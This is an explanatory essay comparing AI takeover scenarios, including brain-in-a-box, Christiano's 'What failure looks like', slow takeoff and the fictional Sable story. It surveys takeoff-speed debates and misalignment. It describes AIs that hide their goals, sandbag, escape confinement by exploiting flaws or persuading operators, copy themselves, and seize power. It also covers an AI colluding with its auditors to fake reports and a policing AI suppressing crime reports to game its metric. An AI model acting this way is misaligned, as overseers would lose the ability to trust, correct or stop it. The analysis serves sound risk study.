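# AI takeover scenarios compared: brain-in-a-box, What failure looks like, Production Web, flash economy and soft takeoff

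## What an AI takeover scenario is, and the terms used to compare them

An AI takeover scenario is a story about how artificial intelligence systems could come to control the future against human wishes. Between 2008 and 2021, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, wrote several such stories, mostly as blog posts and forum essays. Later writing about AI risk draws on these stories and often conflates them.

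Two authors can both predict an AI takeover and mean quite different events. One may mean that a single program in one laboratory becomes far more intelligent than any human within days and then overpowers everybody. The other may mean that, over some years, thousands of automated companies, each doing roughly what its owners asked for, crowd people out of every important decision. An objection that refutes one of these predictions may not apply to the other. The remedies also differ. The obvious remedy for the first danger is to get the program's design right before anybody switches it on. One well-designed program would change little in the second case, where the remedies start to look like competition policy.

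### What counts as a takeover

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) defines an AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. A takeover in this sense need not be violent or come as a surprise. The definition covers a superintelligent machine that seizes power by disabling every army and then pursues its own goals. It also covers people handing the running of police forces, companies and ministries to a collection of AI systems one task at a time, because the systems do each task better, until human intentions no longer have much effect on where society is going.

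There are cases in between. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines military leaders who still hold all their formal authority but issue an order and find that their automated institutions do not carry it out, which could happen without any violence.

The definition also excludes some disasters. A dictator who conquers the world with obedient AI weapons has not caused an AI takeover, because the weapons serve his goals; Clarke and Martin count war and misuse separately. It is harder to separate takeover from coexistence with powerful machines. One reader objected to Clarke and Martin that this boundary is soft, and that an economy in which AI systems trade and cooperate with people might turn out fine. They agreed that the boundary is somewhat blurred, but thought outcomes would probably fall into two groups, because people either keep control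 of the future or lose more of it over time. In their view, a world in which people compete with AI systems and still get what they want is not a takeover.

### Fast and slow takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, this takes days to months. For example, a laboratory's system might match a good human researcher in March and outperform the entire human research community by April. In a slow, or soft, takeoff, progress is continuous and takes years. Each generation of systems is somewhat better than the last, and businesses and governments use every intermediate version.

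Authors use "slow takeoff" to mean different things. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists the timescales from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Much of what later authors call slow would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. Christiano instead defined the terms by economic growth, and his test has become a common reference point. Takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

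A slow takeoff would still be fast in the everyday sense. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which means it grows a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. In a slow takeoff, the whole world economy would first grow at a rate that no large country has kept up for long, and then grow faster still. Christiano's slogan, as Kokotajlo (2019) reports it in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, is that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Changes that took a century then would take one to ten years.

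A slow takeoff might transform the world at an earlier date than a fast one. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that this could well happen, and criticizes the use of "slow" to mean "smooth". If weaker AI systems are already useful enough to speed up the economy and research, the upheaval starts earlier than it would if nothing much happened until a breakthrough.

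*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) collects about a dozen competing definitions and points out that Christiano's doesn't cover the possibility that world output never doubles in a single year, whatever AI can do. Barnett calls this "no takeoff".

### One winner or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, ask whether the future will be shaped by a single superintelligence (a unipolar outcome) or by several (a multipolar one). Writers on AI takeover use the terms a little more loosely, so the single winner may also be a project, such as a company or government programme together with its AI. If one firm's system runs the world's armies, banks and power stations, the outcome is unipolar. If hundreds of AI systems run them, bargaining with one another, and none can dictate to the rest, it is multipolar. Both terms describe the final outcome, so a scenario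 that begins with many rival systems can still be unipolar if it ends with one.

For that to happen, some system or project has to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Kokotajlo's example is the Germany of 1939 sent back to 1910, facing the whole world with equipment thirty years ahead of anyone else's. The term refers only to the ability to dominate. Whoever has it may be too cautious or scrupulous to use it, or may try and fail through bad luck.

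The speed of a takeoff can affect whether it ends with one winner or many, but doesn't determine it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argue that a slow takeoff makes a multipolar outcome, one with many winners, more likely, because the creators of a commercial AI would probably license out copies and competitors would have time to catch up. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, puts speed and the number of winners on a two-by-two grid and tells multipolar stories at both speeds. The main point of Kokotajlo's post is that a slow takeoff could have a single winner.

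### Where the wrong goals come from

Engineers build an AI system by choosing an objective, a rule that scores the system's behaviour, and a training process then adjusts the system until it scores well. Researchers distinguish two faults in this process that could lead a system to pursue goals its makers do not share.

*Outer misalignment* means that the objective itself rewards something other than what people want. Suppose engineers train a policing system to reduce the number of reported crimes. The system can do this by preventing crime or by frightening victims into silence, and the objective rewards both equally. Reported crime is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people value. Clarke and Martin treat outer misalignment as a matter of degree. An objective that rewards a system for trying to help its operators lies near the good end of the scale, and one that rewards making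 as many paperclips as possible lies near the bad end.

*Inner misalignment* means that the system acquires a goal in training that differs from the training objective. For example, a system's main goal might become avoiding shutdown. During training it would behave exactly as its engineers wish, because misbehaviour would get it shut down, and so it would score very well. The engineers could not use the scores to distinguish it from a system whose goal is to do the task.

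Human evolution is the usual analogy for inner misalignment. Natural selection favored those of our ancestors who were best at passing on their genes, but humans do not have that as their goal. They want food, company, comfort and love, all of which used to go along with leaving descendants, and now that they understand the connection they use contraception. The analogy is limited because evolution had no engineers inspecting its results. It does, however, address the natural first question about inner misalignment, which is how training a system for one goal could produce a system that pursues another.

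A better objective helps against outer misalignment but may do nothing against inner misalignment, since a system with an unrelated goal can score well even on a flawless objective. Neither fault has to involve a misunderstanding. Clarke and Martin, who credit the point to the researcher Richard Ngo, stress that a superintelligent system would probably understand what people want but not care.

The distinction can be hard to apply. Christiano remarks in *What failure looks like* that there is no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing the proxy. From the outside, a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources could be either.

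### Warning shots and the point of no return

A *warning shot* is a small or medium accident that reveals the danger before it is irreversible. Clarke and Martin give an example from Christiano's later work, in which an AI-run factory colludes with the AI systems that audit it to report excellent quarterly results with no actual revenue. If somebody finds out while people can still switch both systems off, society learns about the danger with little harm done.

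Researchers disagree about whether warning shots will come and whether they would help. Christiano observes that a society good at catching small failures may therefore never see a medium-sized one, and so may never find the will for an expensive response. Clarke and Martin add that accidents could do more harm than good if they erode public trust and damage the institutions that would have to act on the lesson.

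The *point of no return* is the moment after which humans can no longer regain control. It may pass unnoticed. In the brain-in-a-box scenario, it may pass inside one laboratory before anybody outside has heard of the system. In Christiano's scenario, military leaders discover that they are past it only when they give the order. Where people hand over power gradually, there may be no single such moment. The term is more general than decisive strategic advantage, because humans could permanently lose control to many systems, none of which could conquer the world alone.

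### How the stories descend from one another

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated what would happen when machines reached human ability. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve so quickly that the world could not control it. Hanson thought it unlikely that one project, or even a few, would get that far ahead of everybody else. Barnett points out that Hanson also expected fast progress, since he argued that machine intelligence could have the economy doubling within months. The two disagreed about how unevenly progress would be distributed at least as much as about its pace. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) later made the single-system scenario famous, though the book contains many others.

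The later stories grew out of doubt that one system would take by surprise a world otherwise much like today's. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it probably would not, because somebody nearly always builds a slightly worse version of a thing first, and a slightly worse superhuman AI would already have transformed the world. His *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019, opens by rejecting the "stereotyped image" of a malicious system that ambushes its creators. However, he wrote that with a fast enough takeoff he would expect something more like that image, with the same basic problems playing out inside one laboratory. In August 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo replied to those who had concluded from Christiano's view that no single project could win. He accepted the slow takeoff for the sake of argument and claimed that one project still might. In March 2021 Andrew Critch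 published two stories, the slow Production Web and the much quicker flash economy, in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. Critch's post reminded Christiano of a draft he had written some months earlier, which he released in April 2021 as *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. By then even people who followed the discussion closely had trouble telling the stories apart. Clarke and Martin, who say they had been confused for a while themselves, wrote two posts in 2021, one on how the scenarios differ and one on what each assumes.

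### What a scenario is for

None of these writers claims to know what will happen. "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely," Christiano writes in *What failure looks like*. For example, a story with ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, has about an 11 percent chance of coming true in full. His second story is even less of a forecast, because he deliberately made alignment harder, society better at handling AI, and the outcome worse than he expects. He guesses that the story lies around the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those counts.

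A scenario can test whether a mechanism is coherent. Writing out a plausible-sounding claim, such as "competition could push humans out of control", as a sequence of events forces the author to explain what regulators are doing in the meantime, why the companies' owners do not object, and what prevents people from shutting the machines down. If any step lacks a believable explanation, the mechanism is doubtful. Critch makes this use of stories unusually visible by telling the Production Web three times, changing which jobs the machines take over first and how the banks respond. Each version has the same outcome. Showing that companies will automate engineers before managers would therefore correct a detail without undermining the argument. To undermine it, a critic would have to show that competitive pressure is too weak to have the effects that every version attributes to it.

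Scenarios are also useful for testing plans. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes a family of methods that judge a strategy against several plausible futures rather than a single predicted one. It treats scenario planning and forecasting as complementary, because a worked-out scenario shows which questions are worth forecasting. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since applied the idea to policy in "AI 2040", a roadmap for delaying superintelligence. The host of a Lawfare podcast describes their method, "scenario scrutiny", as testing a proposal by spelling out how it might work in practice.

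Even a coherent mechanism may never operate, and a collection of takeover stories is a biased sample of possible futures because every story has to end in a takeover. In several stories in Clarke and Martin's collection, people correct the machines' misbehaviour case by case, which works well for a time and then fails. Clarke and Martin told a reader that the corrections fail because these are takeover stories, and that in reality such corrections might keep working.

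## Brain-in-a-box: one system becomes superintelligent and seizes control

In the oldest of these scenarios, a single project builds an AI that is good at improving AI. The system improves itself until it is far more intelligent than any human, hides its intentions, escapes the laboratory and takes control of a world that still looks much like today's. The whole sequence might take weeks, and nobody gets the chance to correct the AI's misbehaviour case by case.

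Yudkowsky popularized the name but didn't invent it. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, where the two resumed their 2008 argument in front of an audience, he describes a scenario that "someone else" had once called a "brain in a box in a basement". He said he loved the phrase, so he stole it. In this scenario, a small team of programmers arrives at some deep new insights, combines them with what other scientists have published, works alone for a while and produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

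### From the basement to world control

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) briefly describes what happens next. The system, which begins with an internet connection, makes the easiest improvements first. It rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on other people's servers, which gives it orders of magnitude more hardware. This goes quickly because it doesn't require a new chip factory. By the time the easy gains run out, the system can solve scientific problems that humans have been unable to solve, such as predicting how a protein will fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within seventy-two hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. These build faster processors and whatever else the system needs, giving it its own industrial base.

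The protein-prediction step in this example did not need a superintelligence. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program, largely solved that problem in 2020. Building a working molecular factory is far harder. Yudkowsky warned that any story this concrete brings in many extra assumptions. The scenario requires some quick route from digital to physical power, but not necessarily one that uses proteins.

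Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the developers' role in more detail. In his scenario, programmers at first do most of the work of improving the system. Past a certain point the system does most of it, and its abilities increase rapidly. It then prepares in secret, because it understands that its makers would switch it off if they knew its goals. It behaves as a harmless, cooperative system would, and may pretend to be less capable than it is. Once it is too powerful for anyone to stop, it ceases to cooperate, a change Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". If he is right, a long record of good behaviour in the laboratory is poor evidence of safety, because a system with bad goals would produce the same record.

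The system could escape the laboratory by finding a flaw in the computers that confine it, or by persuading one of its operators to let it out. Its owners might also release it because it would be worth a great deal of money. Once it has what it needs, it acts openly. Bostrom imagines tiny weapons, manufactured in secret all over the world, that attack everywhere at once. In another scenario he describes, the system never targets people, but they die because its construction projects destroy the places they live in.

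This scenario depends heavily on the AI's ability, because the system starts with no army, money or territory and must still gain a decisive strategic advantage. The scenario assumes very little about society. One team has to build the system and fail to contain it, but people don't have to ignore years of accidents, and economic pressure doesn't have to force dangerous machines into every industry.

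### Whether it matters what the system wants

The scenario has an outer-misaligned version and an inner-misaligned one. In the outer-misaligned version, the system learns exactly the goal its engineers trained it to pursue, such as maximising production, and keeps pursuing it long after the results have stopped benefiting people. In the inner-misaligned version, the system learns a goal that nobody chose. For example, gaining resources may have helped with so many training tasks that the system comes to pursue resources for their own sake.

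Clarke and Martin suspect that most people who find the scenario plausible, including Yudkowsky, worry more about the goal that nobody chose. But they doubt that the difference much affects how the scenario unfolds. A system that wants maximum production needs power and needs to stay switched on, and so does a system with almost any other goal. Either one would therefore hide its intentions, escape and remove the people who could interfere. The two systems would differ only in what they did with the world afterwards. Clarke and Martin mention one possible exception, which is that early on, humans might be able to bargain with or blackmail an outer-misaligned system by threatening what it wants, because they would know what that was.

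The difference matters more to engineers trying to prevent the takeover, because a better training objective might rule out the outer-misaligned version but not the inner-misaligned one.

Yudkowsky says in a footnote that an AI's rise to great power could be good or bad, depending strictly on its goals. The scenario therefore combines a claim about how fast an AI's intelligence grows with a claim about its goals, and it's possible to believe one without the other.

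### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good made the basic argument for why machine intelligence could increase quickly. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

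The word "unquestionably" depends on an unstated premise, that each improvement makes the next one easier to get, or at least not too much harder. If the difficulty of further progress rises faster than the machine's ability, the process peters out. Yudkowsky's paper is about this premise, which he calls the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent a mind becomes, and how soon, when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

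He begins with a simpler process, the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team set off in Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which may split more atoms. The reaction grows exponentially if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies away if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's pile the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after twenty-eight minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same average, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

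The uranium example is useful because it separates the size of a return from the time it takes to arrive, though Yudkowsky says he does not intend it as an argument by analogy. A system that rewrites its own code might benefit within hours, but if it has to wait for a new chip factory, the benefit takes years to arrive.

He then describes what would happen at three levels of return. Poor returns would lead to an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science take exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Suppose, then, that a system invests 1,000 units of work in itself and gets back only the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.908. If it adds that gain to its investment and tries again, it gets about 6.915. In this scenario, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish little more than one of him, and life would go on mostly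 as before.

If returns were like those of the present world economy, the result would be an "intelligence combustion". AI systems would take over more and more of the world's intellectual work, and growth would speed up gradually until the economy doubled every year or even every month. No single system would contribute much compared with everyone else's efforts. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

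A true "intelligence explosion" needs returns that are both large and quick. Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so substantial gains in intelligence don't seem to need exponentially more effort. Humans then produced farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their brains. An AI could use its gains to improve its own mind, so he argues that its growth should be much steeper than ours. He concedes that the evolutionary comparison is "incredibly oversimplified". It also compares natural selection with engineering, and a gain that was easy for one may be hard for the other.

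Bostrom puts the question into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of making it smarter still. If a laboratory doubles its effort and the problem has meanwhile become twice as hard, progress continues at the same rate.

Now suppose that the system supplies all the effort itself, so that optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. Suppose also that recalcitrance rises or falls as some power of I. The formula then reduces to a toy equation:

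dI/dt = k · I^r

Here k sets the overall pace and r describes the returns. If r = 1, recalcitrance is constant, and doubling the system's intelligence doubles its speed of improvement. If r = 2, each gain makes the next one easier, and doubling intelligence quadruples the speed. If r = 0.5, each gain makes the next one harder, and doubling intelligence raises the speed by 41 percent. With k = 1 per year and I starting at 1, the results are as follows.

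| Returns | First doubling (1 to 2) | Last doubling (50 to 100) | Whole hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 6 months | 4 days | 0.99 years |
| r = 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 4.6 years |
| r = 0.5 | 10 months | 5.9 years | 18 years |

The three cases start out so much alike that someone who saw only noisy measurements of the first doubling could have trouble telling them apart. By the last doubling, the system with r = 2 takes four days to make the same gain that takes the system with r = 0.5 nearly six years.

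These numbers aren't forecasts. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it isn't clear what a hundredfold gain would be, and r could easily change along the way. With r = 2, the equation reaches infinity after exactly one year, which is impossible, so something has to stop the process before then. Much of the dispute is therefore about the value of r, which bottlenecks take effect, and when.

A shortage of computing power could slow an intelligence explosion, and so could the time experiments take. Suppose that researchers spend half their time thinking and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. A machine that thinks infinitely fast, but waits just as long, would only double the pace of research. People who expect an explosion answer that an intelligent system would try to shorten the wait. Yudkowsky points out that uranium bricks won't push out a control rod, but a rational agent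 looks for ways around whatever is holding it back. It might design better experiments, or steal the computers to run them all at once. This is a reasonable point about obstacles in general, but it doesn't show that every obstacle has a quick way around it, and some experiments can't be sped up.

### Hanson: progress comes from many hands

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the exchange took place. Hanson opened it in 2008 by describing an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. UberTool plans to keep the main improvements to itself, repeat the cycle of improvement until its costs are far below everyone else's, and then suddenly expand to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.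 He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

Hanson thought a real team had once come close to trying this. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart had picked the most powerful invention of the century, understood its purpose before nearly everyone else, and had a skilled team using it to improve their own tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without displacing anybody. Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because a tool needs thousands of small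 insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it.

Hanson also wrote that a winner tends to pull far ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when one victory makes the next more likely. The gap narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards and when they buy from one another. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals, but farming and industry spread far more evenly. He attributed the more even spread mainly to information leaks and thought it boded well for the future.

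Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added to it. One addition was "recursivity", the speed with which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought recursivity and the accumulated advantage from earlier wins together explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. A mouse and a text editor may save an engineer some time but don't improve the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own reasoning can use that better reasoning to make further improvements.

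In 2011 Yudkowsky argued from a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains have nearly all the same areas as ours, and the two species separated only about five million years ago, which he thought too short a time for evolution to have added much. Yet humans are ahead in every branch of science, so a modest change in design can apparently take a species from irrelevance to dominance. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers were about ten major insights short of a working mind, each comparable to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He expected one project to get there first. That project would then have a mind it could keep improving, while the rest of the world still relied on human brains, which people cannot modify.

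In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether those who start an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) reports that Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32 and Hanson's from 40 to 33. Hanson finished one vote ahead, but mostly the audience had become less sure, and he said that contrarians usually win such debates. He concluded that one team was quite unlikely to find an architectural innovation so powerful that it could go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks.

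The evidence since then has been mixed for both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson expected useful intelligence to need a huge stock of separate knowledge and skills. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, look more like what Yudkowsky expected, since one fairly general learning method produces skill in law, chemistry and programming together. A comment quoted on the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* concedes that some of Hanson's forecasts have fared badly for this sort of reason, but maintains that nothing is challenging "the basic economics". That seems about right, because the leading companies learn from one another's methods, have generally stayed within months of each other, and need enormous data centres, and no small, isolated project has matched them so far.

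### Christiano: a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano accepts more of the story than the label "slow takeoff" suggests. The same wiki page quotes him saying that an intelligence explosion "seems very likely" and that he doesn't disagree with the central thesis of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he disputes that the explosion would start in a world like today's. He argues that somebody will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anybody builds one that is great at it.

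Suppose a system appears that triples the speed of AI research. Before it, there was presumably a system that raised the speed by half, and before that, one that raised it by a tenth. Each would have been worth a lot of money, so companies would have sold it and their rivals would have copied it. By the time the system that triples the speed appears, the whole field is already moving faster, and competing systems are nearly as good. The self-improvement that Yudkowsky expects within a single system has been happening across an entire industry. This argument is strongest where many well-funded people are already trying to do the same thing, because they are unlikely to miss an easy gain for long.

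Christiano also answers the argument from chimpanzees. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for being good at science. The abilities that led to science became valuable only late, and humans then changed quickly. AI developers care about useful work from the start, so they would notice a system that was slightly useful for research and put their effort there long before it approached human level. If he is right, the jump from ape to human was sudden mostly because evolution began selecting for different abilities, and we shouldn't expect a similar jump in AI, where developers have always rewarded usefulness.

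The original scenario therefore needs a reason why the slightly worse version didn't come first, or why it came and made no difference. A project could keep its intermediate systems secret, or there may be a threshold below which a design is nearly worthless and above which it is enormously valuable. The most detailed recent defence of the scenario relies on a threshold.

### Byrnes: the basement without self-improvement

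Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, defends the brain-in-a-box scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), though he acknowledges that most researchers in his field regard it as somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already refuted. ("Foom" refers to a sudden jump to superintelligence.) He thinks those researchers are extrapolating from the wrong kind of AI. In his view, language models will never be able to do everything that people can do, and superintelligence will come from a different type of AI, which he expects to resemble the learning algorithm of the human brain.

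Byrnes's evidence that a better algorithm exists is the human brain. Its design must be fairly simple, because it has to fit into a small genome. It must also be extremely general, because humans invented computers and rocket ships with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah. Eight billion people have roughly the same brain, and someone who takes up industrial design doesn't need a new one. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.

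Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI could learn from scratch, up to human level, on something like a single gaming graphics card. He expects it to take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from first doing anything impressive to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, puts that figure in the millions. Byrnes thinks the transition would take two years at most, and that it might conceivably happen within a single training run. He also expects that few people would have heard of the new systems until it was over. His central expectation is therefore superintelligence loose on the internet in a world not wildly different from today's.

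Byrnes's scenario doesn't need an intelligence explosion. In the terms of Bostrom's formula, the speed in the usual story comes from a huge rise in optimisation power as AI systems take over the research. Byrnes instead expects it to come from low recalcitrance, meaning that once somebody has the right idea, the remaining work is easy enough for even a small human team to finish quickly. Self-improvement might then shorten the last stretch, but he thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on it, because a machine that is excellent at AI research is already past the stage people argue about.

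Byrnes answers Christiano's objection with cases in which people overlooked a valuable idea for years, such as wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. But no industry was spending billions of dollars to find those ideas, and Byrnes admits that such breakthroughs are rare. His better argument is that a smooth takeoff needs something to slow it down. The new systems would have to be impressive but lack some ingredient needed for superintelligence, and still lack it after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes can't think what that ingredient would be.

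Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested an answer in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. The first versions of the new algorithm will probably be inefficient. They might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain does to match a top expert, and closing that gap takes time. So he expects somebody with a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. People could also combine the new method with language models, which would bring benefits sooner and make the transition smoother. Even in the board game Go, which the program AlphaZero learned from scratch, Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes perhaps 30 to 300 times more computing. He guesses that the takeoff would last between six months and a few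 years, with some chance of a decade.

Byrnes replied that an early version of the new algorithm may well exist, but that nobody will find it impressive until it does things language models cannot, and by then it will be nearly finished. Another commenter objected that evolution only makes small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm can't be all-or-nothing. Someone else answered that engineers also developed the steam engine in small steps, yet a copy of a modern one, built piece by piece, may do nothing until the last piece is in place.

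The exchange suggests that Byrnes's story is internally consistent, which is about all he hopes to show. It is weaker as a forecast, because it depends mainly on his claims about the gaming card and the 0 to 30 person-years. Both claims rest on his opinions about how the brain computes, which nobody can yet check.

If Byrnes is right about them, it's hard to see how anyone else could keep up. He doubts that a world full of ordinary AI systems would leave a newcomer little to take. Some people hope it would, because those systems would already have taken the profitable openings and secured the vulnerable computers. But Byrnes argues that five years of middling AI would use up only the opportunities that middling AI can find, and a superintelligence would find many more.

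### Yudkowsky and Soares: the basement becomes a data centre

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, includes a fictional takeover that drops different parts of the original scenario. A large AI company trains a system called Sable much as companies train language models today, and runs it on a huge bank of chips. Sable ends up with strange aims that nobody chose. It conceals them, copies itself onto outside computers, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease that makes people more dependent on AI. It leaps to full superintelligence late in the story, after it has already spread and gathered power.

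This version drops the small team and no longer needs the intelligence explosion to come first. It keeps the single system with a goal nobody chose, which hides its intentions and escapes. It fits the present industry much better than a story about a small team in a basement. The drawback is a longer and more exposed middle stage, in which a system that is clever but not yet unbeatable must avoid detection while it operates in the open world. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the plot only as an illustration. They argue that one can predict who wins without predicting the moves, as when a strong chess program plays an amateur.

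### What present systems can tell us

AI already does much of the work of building software, including AI software. In the *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, from early 2026, the host, a lifelong software engineer, says that he hardly looks at his own code any more. He describes a coding system finishing a job in about thirty minutes that would have taken him a whole weekend. Byrnes admits that, if asked to guess beforehand, he would not have expected language models to get this far. He has also stopped saying that they will "plateau", because chess programs haven't plateaued either and still only play chess. He still expects a new kind of AI because language models struggle more the further they get from their training data, a claim that newer models can test.

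Writing code faster does not yet let each system make a much better successor. A reader of the interview described how language models might create such a loop. A million copies of one model would each work for a week, and the developers would train the next model on what the copies had learned. Byrnes thinks this would fail in the long run because the models would make mistakes, train on them, become confidently wrong, and make more mistakes as a result. Another reader replied that it might go differently if the systems ran real experiments and had people check the results. This is a practical version of the old question about returns, and someone could test it by trying the proposal.

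AI's measured effect on the pace of research is still limited. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on that model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI (September 2026). This is evidence against the view that an intelligence explosion is already well under way. It is consistent with a 50% speed-up or a temporary doubling, and Christiano expects a period of moderate speed-ups to come before larger ones.

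Slow progress so far is weaker evidence against the claim that there is a threshold ahead. As Fermi's team drew out the last control rod in steps, the neutron level rose and then levelled off each time, until one step after which it kept climbing. Someone watching only the graph would have had good reason to expect it to level off again. Fermi knew it wouldn't because he understood what was happening inside the pile, and no one understands minds that well. Slow progress is even weaker evidence against Byrnes's claim, which is about a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet. He would expect progress with language models to be slow anyway.

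If today's evidence can hardly count against a claim, it can't do much to support it either. Byrnes does at least name things he says language models will never do, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If one did, he would lose his main reason for expecting a different kind of machine.

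## What failure looks like, part one: machines optimise what can be measured

In part one of *What failure looks like*, people lose their influence little by little while each AI system pursues roughly the target its owners set. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Unlike in the brain-in-a-box scenario, no system seizes control.

"What failure looks like" starts with the example of a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages on Bob, see which ones work, and use more of those. But if the campaigner wants to help Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, she can't use a quick experiment to check whether she has succeeded, so she has to understand the question herself.

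Many goals come in pairs like this, where one is easy to measure and the other is what people care about. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime. An investor can look up her wealth on paper at any moment, but she learns how much control over resources it gives her only when she tries to use it. Christiano also contrasts reporting a satisfying life with living a good one, and feeling less uncertain with knowing more.

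Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score best. Pursuing hard-to-measure goals still depends on people thinking and arguing about what they want, which doesn't speed up in the same way. Christiano therefore expects human reasoning to lose influence over the future.

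People would direct the machines with measurable proxies for what they want, and the proxies would work at first. A company that maximises profit mostly has to make things customers want. Later it may find it more profitable to manipulate customers and capture regulators, and eventually to extort and steal. Laws designed to look effective may solve real problems at first, and later make it harder for voters to notice problems. Investors who try to change the world with their profits would end up surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have succeeded.

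On the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Christiano compared humanity in such a world to someone who is rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever happens. This person can't find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible.

### An illustration: a police force that learns to hide crime

A proxy can come apart from its purpose without any change in the system's goal. The following numbers are invented to show how.

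Suppose a city would have 100 crimes a year if the police did nothing, and victims would report all of them. An AI system runs the police force with a budget of 100 and is scored on how much reported crime falls. Preventing a crime costs 10, while suppressing a report, perhaps by frightening the victim, costs 20. The system therefore spends its whole budget on prevention and stops 10 crimes. Then it gets better at manipulating people, and the cost of suppressing a report drops to 2.

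| Cost of suppressing a report | Crimes prevented | Reports suppressed | Actual crimes | Reported crimes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

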